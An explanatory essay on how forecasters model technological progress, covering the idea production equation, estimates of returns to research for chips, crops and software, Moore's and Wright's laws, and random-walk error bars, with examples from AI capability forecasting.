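# Models of how science and technology progress, and how forecasters use them

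## Three ways to model how research advances

A model of technological progress is a simplified account of how research effort turns into better technology. Economists use such models to explain growth, and forecasters use them to judge when a technology will reach a given cost or level of performance. Some models are equations fitted to decades of data, some are diagrams, and many exist only in somebody's head. Epstein (2008) argued in *Why Model?* that anyone who makes a projection is already using a model, usually one whose assumptions nobody has written down or compared with data. On this view, forecasters can only choose whether to make their model explicit.

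Forecasts about AI can rest on a detailed model that nobody has written down. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them described roughly the same path, in which AI systems become good at programming, then at machine-learning research, and eventually run whole research projects without people. This path is a model because it puts the steps in an order, and at least one participant also expected the second step to be short once the first was complete. Participants disagreed about what would happen after that, with academics more doubtful of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

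### A line, a tree and a network

The simplest model is a single line, which sums up the state of a technology in one number that research pushes upward. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses one number for the chips, which grows steadily at about 35% a year, and one for the researchers behind that growth. It finds that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

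A technology tree instead shows which advances had to exist before others became possible. In the magazine Asterisk, the builder of a "historical tech tree" with more than 1,550 technologies traces the movie camera back to Samuel Colt's revolver. The revolver gave the astronomer Pierre Janssen the idea of a camera with a revolving mechanism, which he built in 1874 to photograph Venus crossing the sun. That camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired the movie camera that Thomas Edison's laboratory produced in 1891.

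In a network model, advances combine earlier ideas, or progress in one field contributes to progress in others. The blog essay *Technological progress* (2021) gives the example of drones, which lightweight computers made possible even while aviation itself improved slowly. Someone who followed only the record of aviation would have had no reason to expect drones.

### Two meanings of "linear" and two of "tree"

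People call a model of progress "linear" for two unrelated reasons. They may mean that it tracks one rising quantity, as a single-line model does, or that an advance passes through fixed steps in order, such as basic research, applied research and development. The second kind is a stage model, and it need not include any numbers. One example is the path that participants described to Field and colleagues, from programming to research to full automation. Real projects tend to go through their stages more than once. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a cycle in which a researcher reads, proposes a hypothesis, tests it, and revises the idea, often after going back to the literature.

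In everyday use, "linear" can also mean growing by the same amount each year. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses this sense when he contrasts "linear" with exponential progress. A single-line model can have either kind of growth. Moore's law, for example, is exponential.

"Tree" is just as ambiguous. The tree that leads from the revolver to the movie camera is a map of prerequisites. Strictly, it is a network, because an invention can build on several earlier ones, as the punch card did on paper and musical organs. Mathematicians call such a map a directed acyclic graph, meaning points joined by arrows that never loop back. This tree is little help in predicting what comes next, and its builder grants that nobody can extrapolate from it to the next big technology.

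In the other tree, the branches are approaches to a problem, and researchers search among them. Some approaches are easy, some are hard and some are dead ends, and most are unexplored when work begins. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) breaks such a search into a method for proposing candidate solutions, a check on each candidate, and a record of what the searcher has tried. The search ends when a candidate passes the check or the budget runs out.

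Forecasters need to know how much is left to discover, which a single number may not show. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) imagine a human and a robot who have each picked four apples from separate trees. The robot reaches only the low branches, so the fruit left on its tree is mostly high, and it would find much more to pick on the human's tree. Cunningham and Shetty therefore describe the state of a technology with two numbers: the share of the fruit still hanging within the robot's reach and the share hanging above it.

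### Effort, difficulty and returns

Research effort means the researchers, money or computing power devoted to a field's problems, measured per year or as a running total. To convert spending into researchers for the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

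Difficulty is how fast further improvement gets harder as the technology improves. Economists call this effect "fishing out", and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports it in virtually every field studied. The paper distinguishes it from "stepping on toes", the loss from adding more researchers at the same time, as when two teams make the same discovery. Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it.

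Returns to research effort combine these two effects into a ratio, the number of times a technology doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative effort. With returns of 1, doubling cumulative effort makes the technology twice as good. With returns of one half, the same improvement takes four times the cumulative effort.

Returns are easy to confuse with research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Research productivity for computer chips has fallen by about 6.8% a year. In a single-line model, research productivity falls whenever improvement gets harder at all, so the fall alone does not show whether returns are high or low.

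### One record, three forecasts

Suppose a field has made three equal advances. The first took one researcher-year (one person working for one year), the second took two, and the third took four. How many researcher-years will the next advance take?

A single-line model gives 8 researcher-years for the fourth advance, because the work required has doubled each time and the model doesn't allow that pattern to change. The date of the advance depends on staffing. One researcher working alone would need eight years. But if the field had grown from one researcher to two and then to four, each advance so far would have taken a year, and a team of eight would deliver the fourth in one more year, assuming no duplicated work. The field's progress would look steady over time, even though each advance takes twice as much work as the last. Moore's law follows the same pattern on a much larger scale.

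In a search model, the same rising costs could mean that researchers have nearly exhausted a branch. The fourth advance might then cost far more than 8, or not exist, while a new branch could bring the cost back down to 1. Suppose a forecaster thinks the next advance is equally likely to cost 1, on a new branch, or 15, on the old one. The average is 8, the same as the estimate from the single line, but the forecaster doesn't expect the advance to cost 8.

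Such resets do happen. Bloom and colleagues consider the succession from steam power to electricity, the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and gene editing, and ask whether new lines of technology might keep research as productive as ever even as research within each line becomes less productive. They find that this has not happened for the United States as a whole, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. This is good evidence against counting on resets to keep a whole economy's research productive, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular field is about to have one.

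When progress stalls, it is also hard to tell whether the problem has little room left for improvement or only the current approach does. *PrimeScientist* (2026) compares two automated research systems on the task of judging whether a language model expresses consistent values. One system's best score levelled off at about 0.73 out of a possible 1, while the other's reached about 0.89. Anyone who saw only the first system's results might have wrongly concluded that little further improvement was possible. Each system ran only once, so luck may explain some of the gap.

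In a network model, the fourth advance may become easier because of work outside the field. If a neighbouring field produces a tool that does three quarters of the work, the effort required drops from 8 to 2. A forecaster could not predict this drop from the sequence 1, 2, 4 and would have to watch neighbouring fields. There is some evidence that this helps. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) linked fields of technology through patent citations and predicted growth in patenting substantially better than standard methods that use only each field's own history.

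The same three numbers support a forecast of 8, an even bet between 1 and 15, or a forecast of 2. The forecasts differ because each model assumes a different process produced the numbers, and we can't determine from the numbers alone which assumption is right.

The same problem arises in forecasting AI. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do the software tasks that the system completes with 50% reliability. It found that the time horizon of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted METR's data with an S-curve, which rises fast and then levels off, and found that the steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. They also built a model by multiplying two S-curves, one for basic language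 models and one for the later technique of training them to reason step by step. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They concluded that data alone could not rule out either continued growth or a plateau.

Later measurements count against the single S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 said the systems of the time could handle tasks of one to two hours, which implies a ceiling of a few hours if the curve was then at its steepest. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of that Anthropic model, tested in March 2026. The two-part curve is harder to judge because METR's chart ended in May 2026, shortly before the projections were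 due to diverge.

### The forecaster's choices, in order

A forecaster first has to decide what to measure. The toy case assumed that its three advances were equal, but a real forecaster has to justify that assumption. Bloom and colleagues count equal percentage improvements as equal advances, which they admit is a convenient definition. The definition affects the answer. If each advance in the toy case doubles performance, a fourth that takes 8 researcher-years implies returns of about 0.9. If each advance improves performance by 10%, the same effort implies returns of about one eighth.

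Time horizons have the same weakness. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in the horizons, but their finding means that equal steps along it can represent unequal gains in ability.

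Next, a forecaster chooses the shape of the model. A single trend line is a reasonable start if a field has kept to one approach and one number captures most of what people want from it. It works poorly if easy discoveries may be running out, or if the next component is likely to come from elsewhere. For AI, the decisive question is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming. Ge and colleagues left that question to people who know the field, since answering it takes knowledge that the curve doesn't contain.

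The data needed to estimate a model depend on its shape. A single-line model needs only two data series, one for the technology and one for the effort put into it. A search model also needs data on failed attempts, which published records mostly leave out. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), for instance, a researcher who works on one approach without success becomes less confident that the problem is easy, and so less hopeful about other approaches. A network model needs data on the links between fields, such as patent citations.

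The last step is to test the model, and a close fit to past data is a weak test. On the data then available, the single S-curve of Ge and colleagues had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but AI systems soon passed the ceiling it implied. Ge and colleagues had warned that they were scoring the curves on the same data used to fit them. A hindcast is a stricter test, in which the forecaster hides the later part of the record, predicts it from the earlier part, and scores the result. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, using a model in which each cost falls at its own steady rate with random shocks. The errors for many different technologies followed one common distribution, so a forecaster can use past forecast errors for other technologies to estimate how far off a new trend forecast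 is likely to be.

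## Estimating what research effort buys when progress is a single line

The cost model that Farmer and Lafond tested has no term for research effort, so it can extend a trend but can't show what would happen if a field doubled its staff or stopped hiring. For that, economists mostly use an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the ways of fitting this equation to data.

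### The idea production equation

The equation gives the yearly gain in a technology:

yearly gain in A = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the state of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and R is the research effort in that year. The constant θ converts units of effort into units of technology.

The duplication parameter λ determines how much the year's gain rises when more researchers work at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the gain if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

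The difficulty parameter β determines how the gain changes as the technology improves. If β is 0, a fixed staff delivers the same percentage improvement every year. The economist Paul Romer assumed this, along with a λ of 1, in an influential 1990 growth model. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, but not by enough to keep percentage growth constant. If β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same absolute amount each year, so percentage growth slows. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

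Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the technology, g_A:

g_A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

When growth is steady, g_A does not change from year to year, so R^λ and A^β must rise at the same rate. If effort grows at the rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λ × g_R, and A^β grows at β × g_A. Setting these equal gives the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β = g_A ÷ g_R

A forecaster therefore needs only two growth rates to estimate r. If effort grows by 5% a year and the technology by 10%, r is 2. Cumulative effort eventually grows at the same 5%, so the technology doubles twice for each doubling of cumulative effort.

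The shortcut gives only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.2 has the same r as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and under steady growth their records look alike. But doubling the staff overnight would double the speed of progress in the first field and raise it by 41% in the second. The shortcut also assumes steady growth, so g_A ÷ g_R overstates r if the technology's growth is slowing and understates it if growth is picking up.

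### Computer chips

For chips, the first growth rate is that of Moore's law, about 35% a year. To get the second, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and converted the total into a number of researchers, as they did for the whole economy. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5, so β is about 0.2 if λ is 1.

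On these figures, each doubling of cumulative effort has produced about five doublings of density, a 32-fold gain. That is a very good return, even though research productivity fell 18-fold over the same period. Productivity fell that far because the industry expanded its research so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make the expansion worthwhile.

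The equation also gives a forecast for a hiring freeze. With constant effort and λ = 1, A^β rises by the same amount each year. For chips, A^β would double in about 14 years, and annual growth in density would have halved by then, to about 17%. Chips would be 32 times as dense as at the start of the freeze, compared with roughly 150 times if effort had kept growing.

These results depend on which research is counted. Many of the firms also work on other products. Semiconductors, for example, accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, effort rose only 8-fold, which implies an r of about 7. When they counted Intel alone, effort rose 347-fold, which implies an r of 2.6. The Intel figure is a poor guide because in 1971 Intel was a young firm with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.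 Its growth mostly reflects work moving from other companies, which a forecaster could not tell from Intel's accounts alone.

### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise for four crops. They measured output as the average yield per acre on US farms, smoothed to remove the effects of weather, and effort as public and private research spending. A narrow count of spending covered only work on seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification, while a broad count added research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year.

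For the whole US economy, output was total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Effort was investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes films, books and music. For individual companies, output was growth in sales and effort was research spending, excluding decades in which sales shrank.

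| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r (1/β, taking λ as 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Company sales, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn, narrow count, 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, broad count | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, narrow count | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
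| Soybeans, broad count | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Wheat, narrow count | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, broad count | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Cotton, narrow count | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Cotton, broad count | +1.3% | −0.9 | none |

Research productivity fell at almost the same rate for chips as for soybeans on the narrow count, but r is about 30 times as high for chips. The estimate can also depend heavily on how research effort is counted. Cotton research got harder on the narrow count but easier on the broad count, where β is negative and r has no sensible value.

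Some of the gap between chips and crops comes from how progress is measured. Density is the number of transistors per unit of area, so a chip with four times the density has transistors half as wide. Measured by width, the same progress is about 17.5% a year instead of 35%, and r falls from 5 to about 2.6. Both measures are valid, so a value of r is meaningful only if the measure is stated. Comparing r between fields makes sense only if a doubling is worth something similar in each.

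Medicine is missing from the table because life expectancy does not grow by a steady percentage. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Bloom and colleagues instead measured progress by the years of life saved by falling death rates, and research effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on a disease. For each published cancer trial, the associated years of life saved per 100,000 people rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than 8 in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Research on a disease can evidently get easier before it gets harder, and an equation with a constant β cannot reproduce that.

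Here too, the estimated fall in research productivity depended on how effort was measured. For all cancers, productivity fell 4.8-fold per clinical trial but only 1.2-fold per publication. For new drugs, it had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, leaving a 5-fold fall from 1970 to 2014.

### Why research productivity falls

The usual interpretation of β is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Research productivity can also fall for other reasons, so a forecaster who attributes the whole decline to β may misjudge how long it will last.

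One rival explanation is the economist Benjamin Jones's "burden of knowledge". As a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. In 2009 Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and that research teams were growing. This burden grows with the stock of knowledge, so in the equation it has the same effect as running out of easy ideas. But the burden would ease if people found faster ways to learn.

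Established researchers also have to keep up with each other. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, model this with discoveries that never get harder. Each researcher has a whole-number level of knowledge and acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. Researchers move up one level when they innovate, and when they absorb someone else's results they jump to that person's level, if it is higher. In the version with full information, everyone knows who is ahead, so only researchers at the front innovate and the rest catch up.

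After each advance, only one researcher is at the new front. The others join one by one until someone at the front acts again, which produces the next advance. In a community of N researchers, the front moves about √(2N/π) levels per unit of time. For 100 researchers that is about 8 levels, so only about 8 in every 100 actions are innovations. For 400 researchers it is about 16, so quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the speed, which corresponds to a λ of one half.

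In the other version of the model, researchers don't know who is ahead, so each one innovates for a fixed share of the time and otherwise learns from a colleague picked at random. The speed of progress then has a ceiling, however large the community grows. Nunn and colleagues' formula for this ceiling peaks at about 1.44 levels per unit of time, when researchers spend about 72% of their time innovating. For a single researcher who only innovated, the speed would be 1 level per unit of time.

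Nunn and colleagues offer this as an alternative explanation for the evidence from Bloom and colleagues. In the chip case, the full-information version can explain only part of the decline. An 18-fold increase in researchers would cut output per researcher by a factor of √18, or about 4, leaving another 4-fold fall unexplained. The low-information version could explain nearly all of it. They did not fit either version to data, so they show only that crowding could produce a large decline. They also cite a study by Chu and Evans, who found slower progress per researcher in larger fields even when the fields were equally mature. Crowding would explain that pattern better than a shortage of easy ideas would.

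Duplicated work also lowers λ. According to Erdil and colleagues, a 2020 review by Sequeira and Neves of many separate estimates found fairly strong diminishing returns from adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, partly because economists don't agree on a better value and partly because duplication should matter less when a field expands gradually. Their broad finding doesn't depend on this choice. With λ at 3/4, the 18-fold fall for chips would shrink to about 9-fold.

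The last explanation is that the people who now go into research are less able. Bloom and colleagues argued that they had already allowed for this, because dividing spending by wages gives less weight to researchers who earn less. But they divided by the average wage of all male graduates. They acknowledged in a footnote that if graduates have become less able on average, that wage has risen too slowly and the calculation overstates the growth in effort.

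Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. They inferred ability from earnings. People who left research had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than the average researcher. In a supplement to the 2026 version, Ekerdt and Wu reported that scientists and engineers of a later generation scored lower on a US aptitude test than those of an earlier one, while other workers' scores showed no such shift. They also found that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. They note that the burden of knowledge could explain part of that gap.

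The decline in researchers' ability should stop once research no longer takes a growing share of the workforce. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that removing this temporary decline from the record makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. In their model, long-run growth is r times the growth of the labour force, so r must also be 1.85 times as high. An estimate of 0.3 for the US economy would become about 0.55.

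### Disputes over what the decline shows

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object first to measuring progress in percentage improvements. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in chips would have risen about 64,000-fold. They also found the choice of unit inconsistent, since Bloom and colleagues measured percentage gains for crop yields and absolute gains for life expectancy, though both grew in a roughly straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that if economists pick whichever unit makes past progress look constant, research productivity will fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

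Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their claim is about exponential growth, which requires more and more research. They added that if a technology grows only linearly while effort grows exponentially, that supports their point. This reply seems good enough for forecasting, because a forecaster wants to know how density will respond to effort, and r relates the two without counting ideas.

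The criticism of total factor productivity is harder to dismiss, and the reply did not address it. US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. Guzey and colleagues conclude that the statistic mixes innovation with recessions, regulation and much else. An r of 0.3 for the whole economy is therefore a much weaker guide to what research can achieve than the r for chips.

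Guzey and colleagues also challenged the chip data, adjusting the 18-fold rise in research effort step by step. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the rise to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had already found. Guzey and colleagues then supposed that half of the remaining research served products such as solar cells, which leaves a 4-fold rise, and that the best engineers had moved to software, which leaves no rise at all. Only the first step rests on data about the firms. Guzey and colleagues called the exercise hypothetical and thought it implausible that effort had really stayed flat, a point Bloom and colleagues also made in reply. If the adjustments were right, the returns to research would look better, since a 4-fold rise in effort implies an r of about 11.

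*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) splits the process into two links, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. It uses 45 years of patent records for US firms, with patents as the measure of ideas. Patents per unit of research rose, and the link between a firm's patenting and its growth in labour productivity stayed fairly steady. However, the growth that remained after controlling for patents declined. This evidence suggests that the slowdown comes from something other than research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that ideas have become harder to sell.

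The patent count is the weak point, because Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in the law alter what a patent means, so firms may be patenting smaller advances. An earlier version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, from 2025, partly answers this objection by reporting little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting. The result also seems to conflict with the weaker citation records that Ekerdt and Wu found among recent inventors. Both findings can be true, since Ekerdt and Wu compared newer inventors with older ones in the same year, and patenting as a whole could have become more productive over time.

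The dispute matters for anyone who expects AI to do research. If the problem is low output per researcher, the economy needs a large supply of AI researchers, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out. If Fort and colleagues are right, much of the extra research might never raise growth. A forecast of chip density or software efficiency is less exposed to this problem than a forecast of GDP, because it doesn't depend on how technical progress turns into economic growth.

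### Choosing the output, the inputs and the lag

The safest output to use is one that engineers measure directly, such as density or yield. Many measures of efficiency are inferred from a model, so changing the model changes the estimates of past efficiency. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing between a quantity, its logarithm and its exponential by asking which would eventually grow exponentially if research effort did, and using that one as A.

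Inputs are usually the harder choice. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because they could not assemble a research series that covered generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, all of which contributed. The cases they published are those for which such a series existed, and these may not be typical. Leaving out an input also distorts estimates of r. Progress in software may depend on computing power for experiments as well as on programmers, and if computing power has grown faster than staff, counting only staff will make them look more productive than they are.

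In a young field, the estimate of r depends as much on whose work is counted as on which kind of input is measured. The number of people working on the leading chess programs can grow far faster than the number working on game-playing programs worldwide, because it starts from almost nothing. When it does, counting only the people working on the leading chess programs gives a lower r for the same progress.

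Research also takes time to produce results. For crops, Bloom and colleagues compared each year's effort with the growth in yields over the following five years. If effort has always grown at the same rate, the lag makes no difference to r, because effort five years ago is a fixed fraction of effort today, which θ absorbs. But the lag matters a great deal after a surge in effort. Suppose effort in some field grew by 5% a year for decades and the technology by 10%, so that r is 2. Effort then grows by 40% a year for five years, but new work takes five years to improve the technology, which meanwhile keeps growing by 10%. Dividing the latest growth rates gives an r of 0.25, which wrongly suggests that the field is nearly exhausted.

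### Computer chess and other software

In most fields, the records are only good enough to divide one growth rate by another. Computer chess is an exception. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, according to Epoch AI's summary of their work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

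Progress in Stockfish was uneven, with a jump in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks, so a simple ratio of growth rates would depend heavily on whether the period included the jump. When the record is this detailed, Erdil and colleagues prefer to model progress as a random process with a steady drift, small fluctuations and occasional jumps. They then look for the parameter values that make the actual record most probable. Their central estimate of r for chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The resulting range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 includes 1, the value that becomes critical once AI systems do the research themselves.

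They also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error), and two kinds of mathematical software, SAT solvers and linear programming. In each case the only output figure was an average growth rate over several years, and the input was the number of authors publishing on the subject. They therefore started with a broad range of plausible values for r and updated it with that one observation. All four central estimates were above 1, but none reliably so, and with one observation per field they could not check whether the equation fits. The output measures also differ between fields. Output in vision is measured by the computing power needed for training, and in reinforcement learning by the amount of practice a program needs. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

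Estimates of r can differ even when they use the same equation and much the same data. For the whole US economy, Epoch AI quotes an r of 0.32 from the 2020 version of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, but got 0.25 in its own replication.

Before relying on these numbers, a forecaster can check whether the equation fits better with the effort data than with λ set to 0, which gives effort no effect. Erdil and colleagues call this a basic threshold and report that in practice often no measure of effort passes it. In those cases, the forecaster can't estimate the effect of extra effort from the record and can use only the technology's own trend.

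## Extending a trend and putting error bars on it

A technology's performance curve shows the trend in its cost or performance over time or over cumulative production. Extending the curve is easier than judging how far to trust the result. To test such extensions, researchers have made thousands of hindcasts, which are forecasts of past outcomes using only earlier data.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

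Most such forecasts use one of two formulas. Moore's law, generalised from transistor counts to the cost of any technology, has cost falling by the same percentage every year:

C = C₀ × e^(−μt)

C₀ is the cost today, and C is the inflation-adjusted cost t years later. μ is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. If μ is 0.10, cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplanes. It has cost falling by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles:

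C = B × X^(−w)

An experience curve gives unit cost as B·X^(−w), where X is cumulative production and B is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of X multiplies cost by 2^(−w). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling cut the price by about 23%. The cut was about 44% for transistors and only 5% for wind turbines. AI scaling laws have a similar form, with computing power in place of production.

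The usual explanation of Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by doing. If so, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. Under Moore's law, extra purchases don't affect cost, because cost depends only on the date.

Past data often fit both laws equally well. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls exponentially at the rate w × g, which is Moore's law with μ = w × g. For solar panels, g was about 0.32 a year and w was 0.38. Their product is about 0.12, the same as the measured yearly fall in the logarithm of the price.

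Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly, even when yearly production is erratic, because one unusual year changes a running total very little. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly growth, measured in logarithms, was 0.63 for production but only 0.21 for cumulative production. The data therefore contain few episodes in which the two laws would predict different costs.

During the Second World War, governments ordered weapons for reasons unrelated to their price. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, prices fell as wartime production rose, and the decline slowed again when demand shrank after the war. This is good evidence that production experience lowers costs, though it does not rule out a separate effect of time. In peacetime, lower prices can also raise production, since cheaper products sell more. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Funk and Magee, who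 found that some technologies improved greatly before manufacturers had produced much of them.

### How far past forecasts missed

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They tested Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula in which cost depends on the current year's production, and two combinations of these. For each technology they made hindcasts from every possible past date.

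Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The comparison slightly favoured Wright's law because its forecasts used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The formula based on yearly production did only slightly worse at short horizons, which suggests that economies of scale account for a good part of the decline in costs.

The error grew with the horizon in much the same way for every formula. Nagy and colleagues measured the square root of the logarithmic error, which started at about 0.17 and rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology has been than from choosing the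 right formula.

Adding variables did not help. A formula combining time and cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, predicting whether the best available performance will advance in a given year. Adding twenty indicators about the products on the market to four measures of past advances made the predictions worse in most of the 19 test years, and the more confident predictions were overconfident.

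### The random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through all the past data, which assumes that cost returns to the line after a bad year. The drawback is clear in their solar forecast, which predicted a sharp price drop in the first year because prices had risen above the trend in the years before 2009. Farmer and Lafond instead started from the latest cost and assumed that shocks last. Their forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

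In this model, a random walk with drift, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the past m yearly changes and projects it over a horizon of τ years. There are two sources of error:

- Future shocks accumulate. Each adds K² to the variance, so τ years of them add K² × τ.
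- The estimated drift is itself uncertain, with variance K²/m. Projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ².

Adding these gives the variance of the forecast error, still in logarithms:

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Since m counts yearly changes, 30 changes require 31 yearly observations. Most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks at short horizons, and from not knowing the true trend once the horizon is longer than the record.

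Suppose the logarithm of cost has fallen by 0.10 a year, with K = 0.15 and m = 30, and the forecaster wants to predict the cost in ten years. The central forecast is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/30) = 0.30, so the standard deviation is about 0.55. One standard deviation either side of the centre gives a range from e^(−1.55) to e^(−0.45), or about 21% to 64% of today's cost.

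That range is too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon as expected from the formula, but squared errors were about twice the expected size, mainly because shocks tend to persist, so a bad year often follows a bad year. With their correction, the range in the example widens to about 18% to 77%, and the chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than today rises from about 3% to 9%.

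Short records need a further correction, because K is also uncertain. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, rises by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3), where m is the number of yearly changes. The increase is only 7% with 30 changes, but with five the expected squared error doubles. Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies are more erratic. A typical K was about 0.10 for a technology whose log cost fell by 0.10 a year and about 0.40 for one whose log cost fell by 0.50. A forecaster with little data can use this pattern as a starting point for estimating K.

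Even the wider range may be too optimistic for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear power. A forecaster working partway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. The hindcasts therefore show how well trends predict costs for technologies that kept improving, and a forecaster with a few promising years of data cannot be sure that a new technology will be one of them. Beyond about 11 years, costs also seemed to fall more slowly than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

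### Solar power, wind and batteries

The same formula can give the odds that one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond compared solar panels, with a drift of −0.10 a year, with an imaginary competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and had no trend. The panels have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years, when their expected cost has fallen to a third of its 2013 level. More erratic costs keep the odds closer to even before and after that date but do not change the date.

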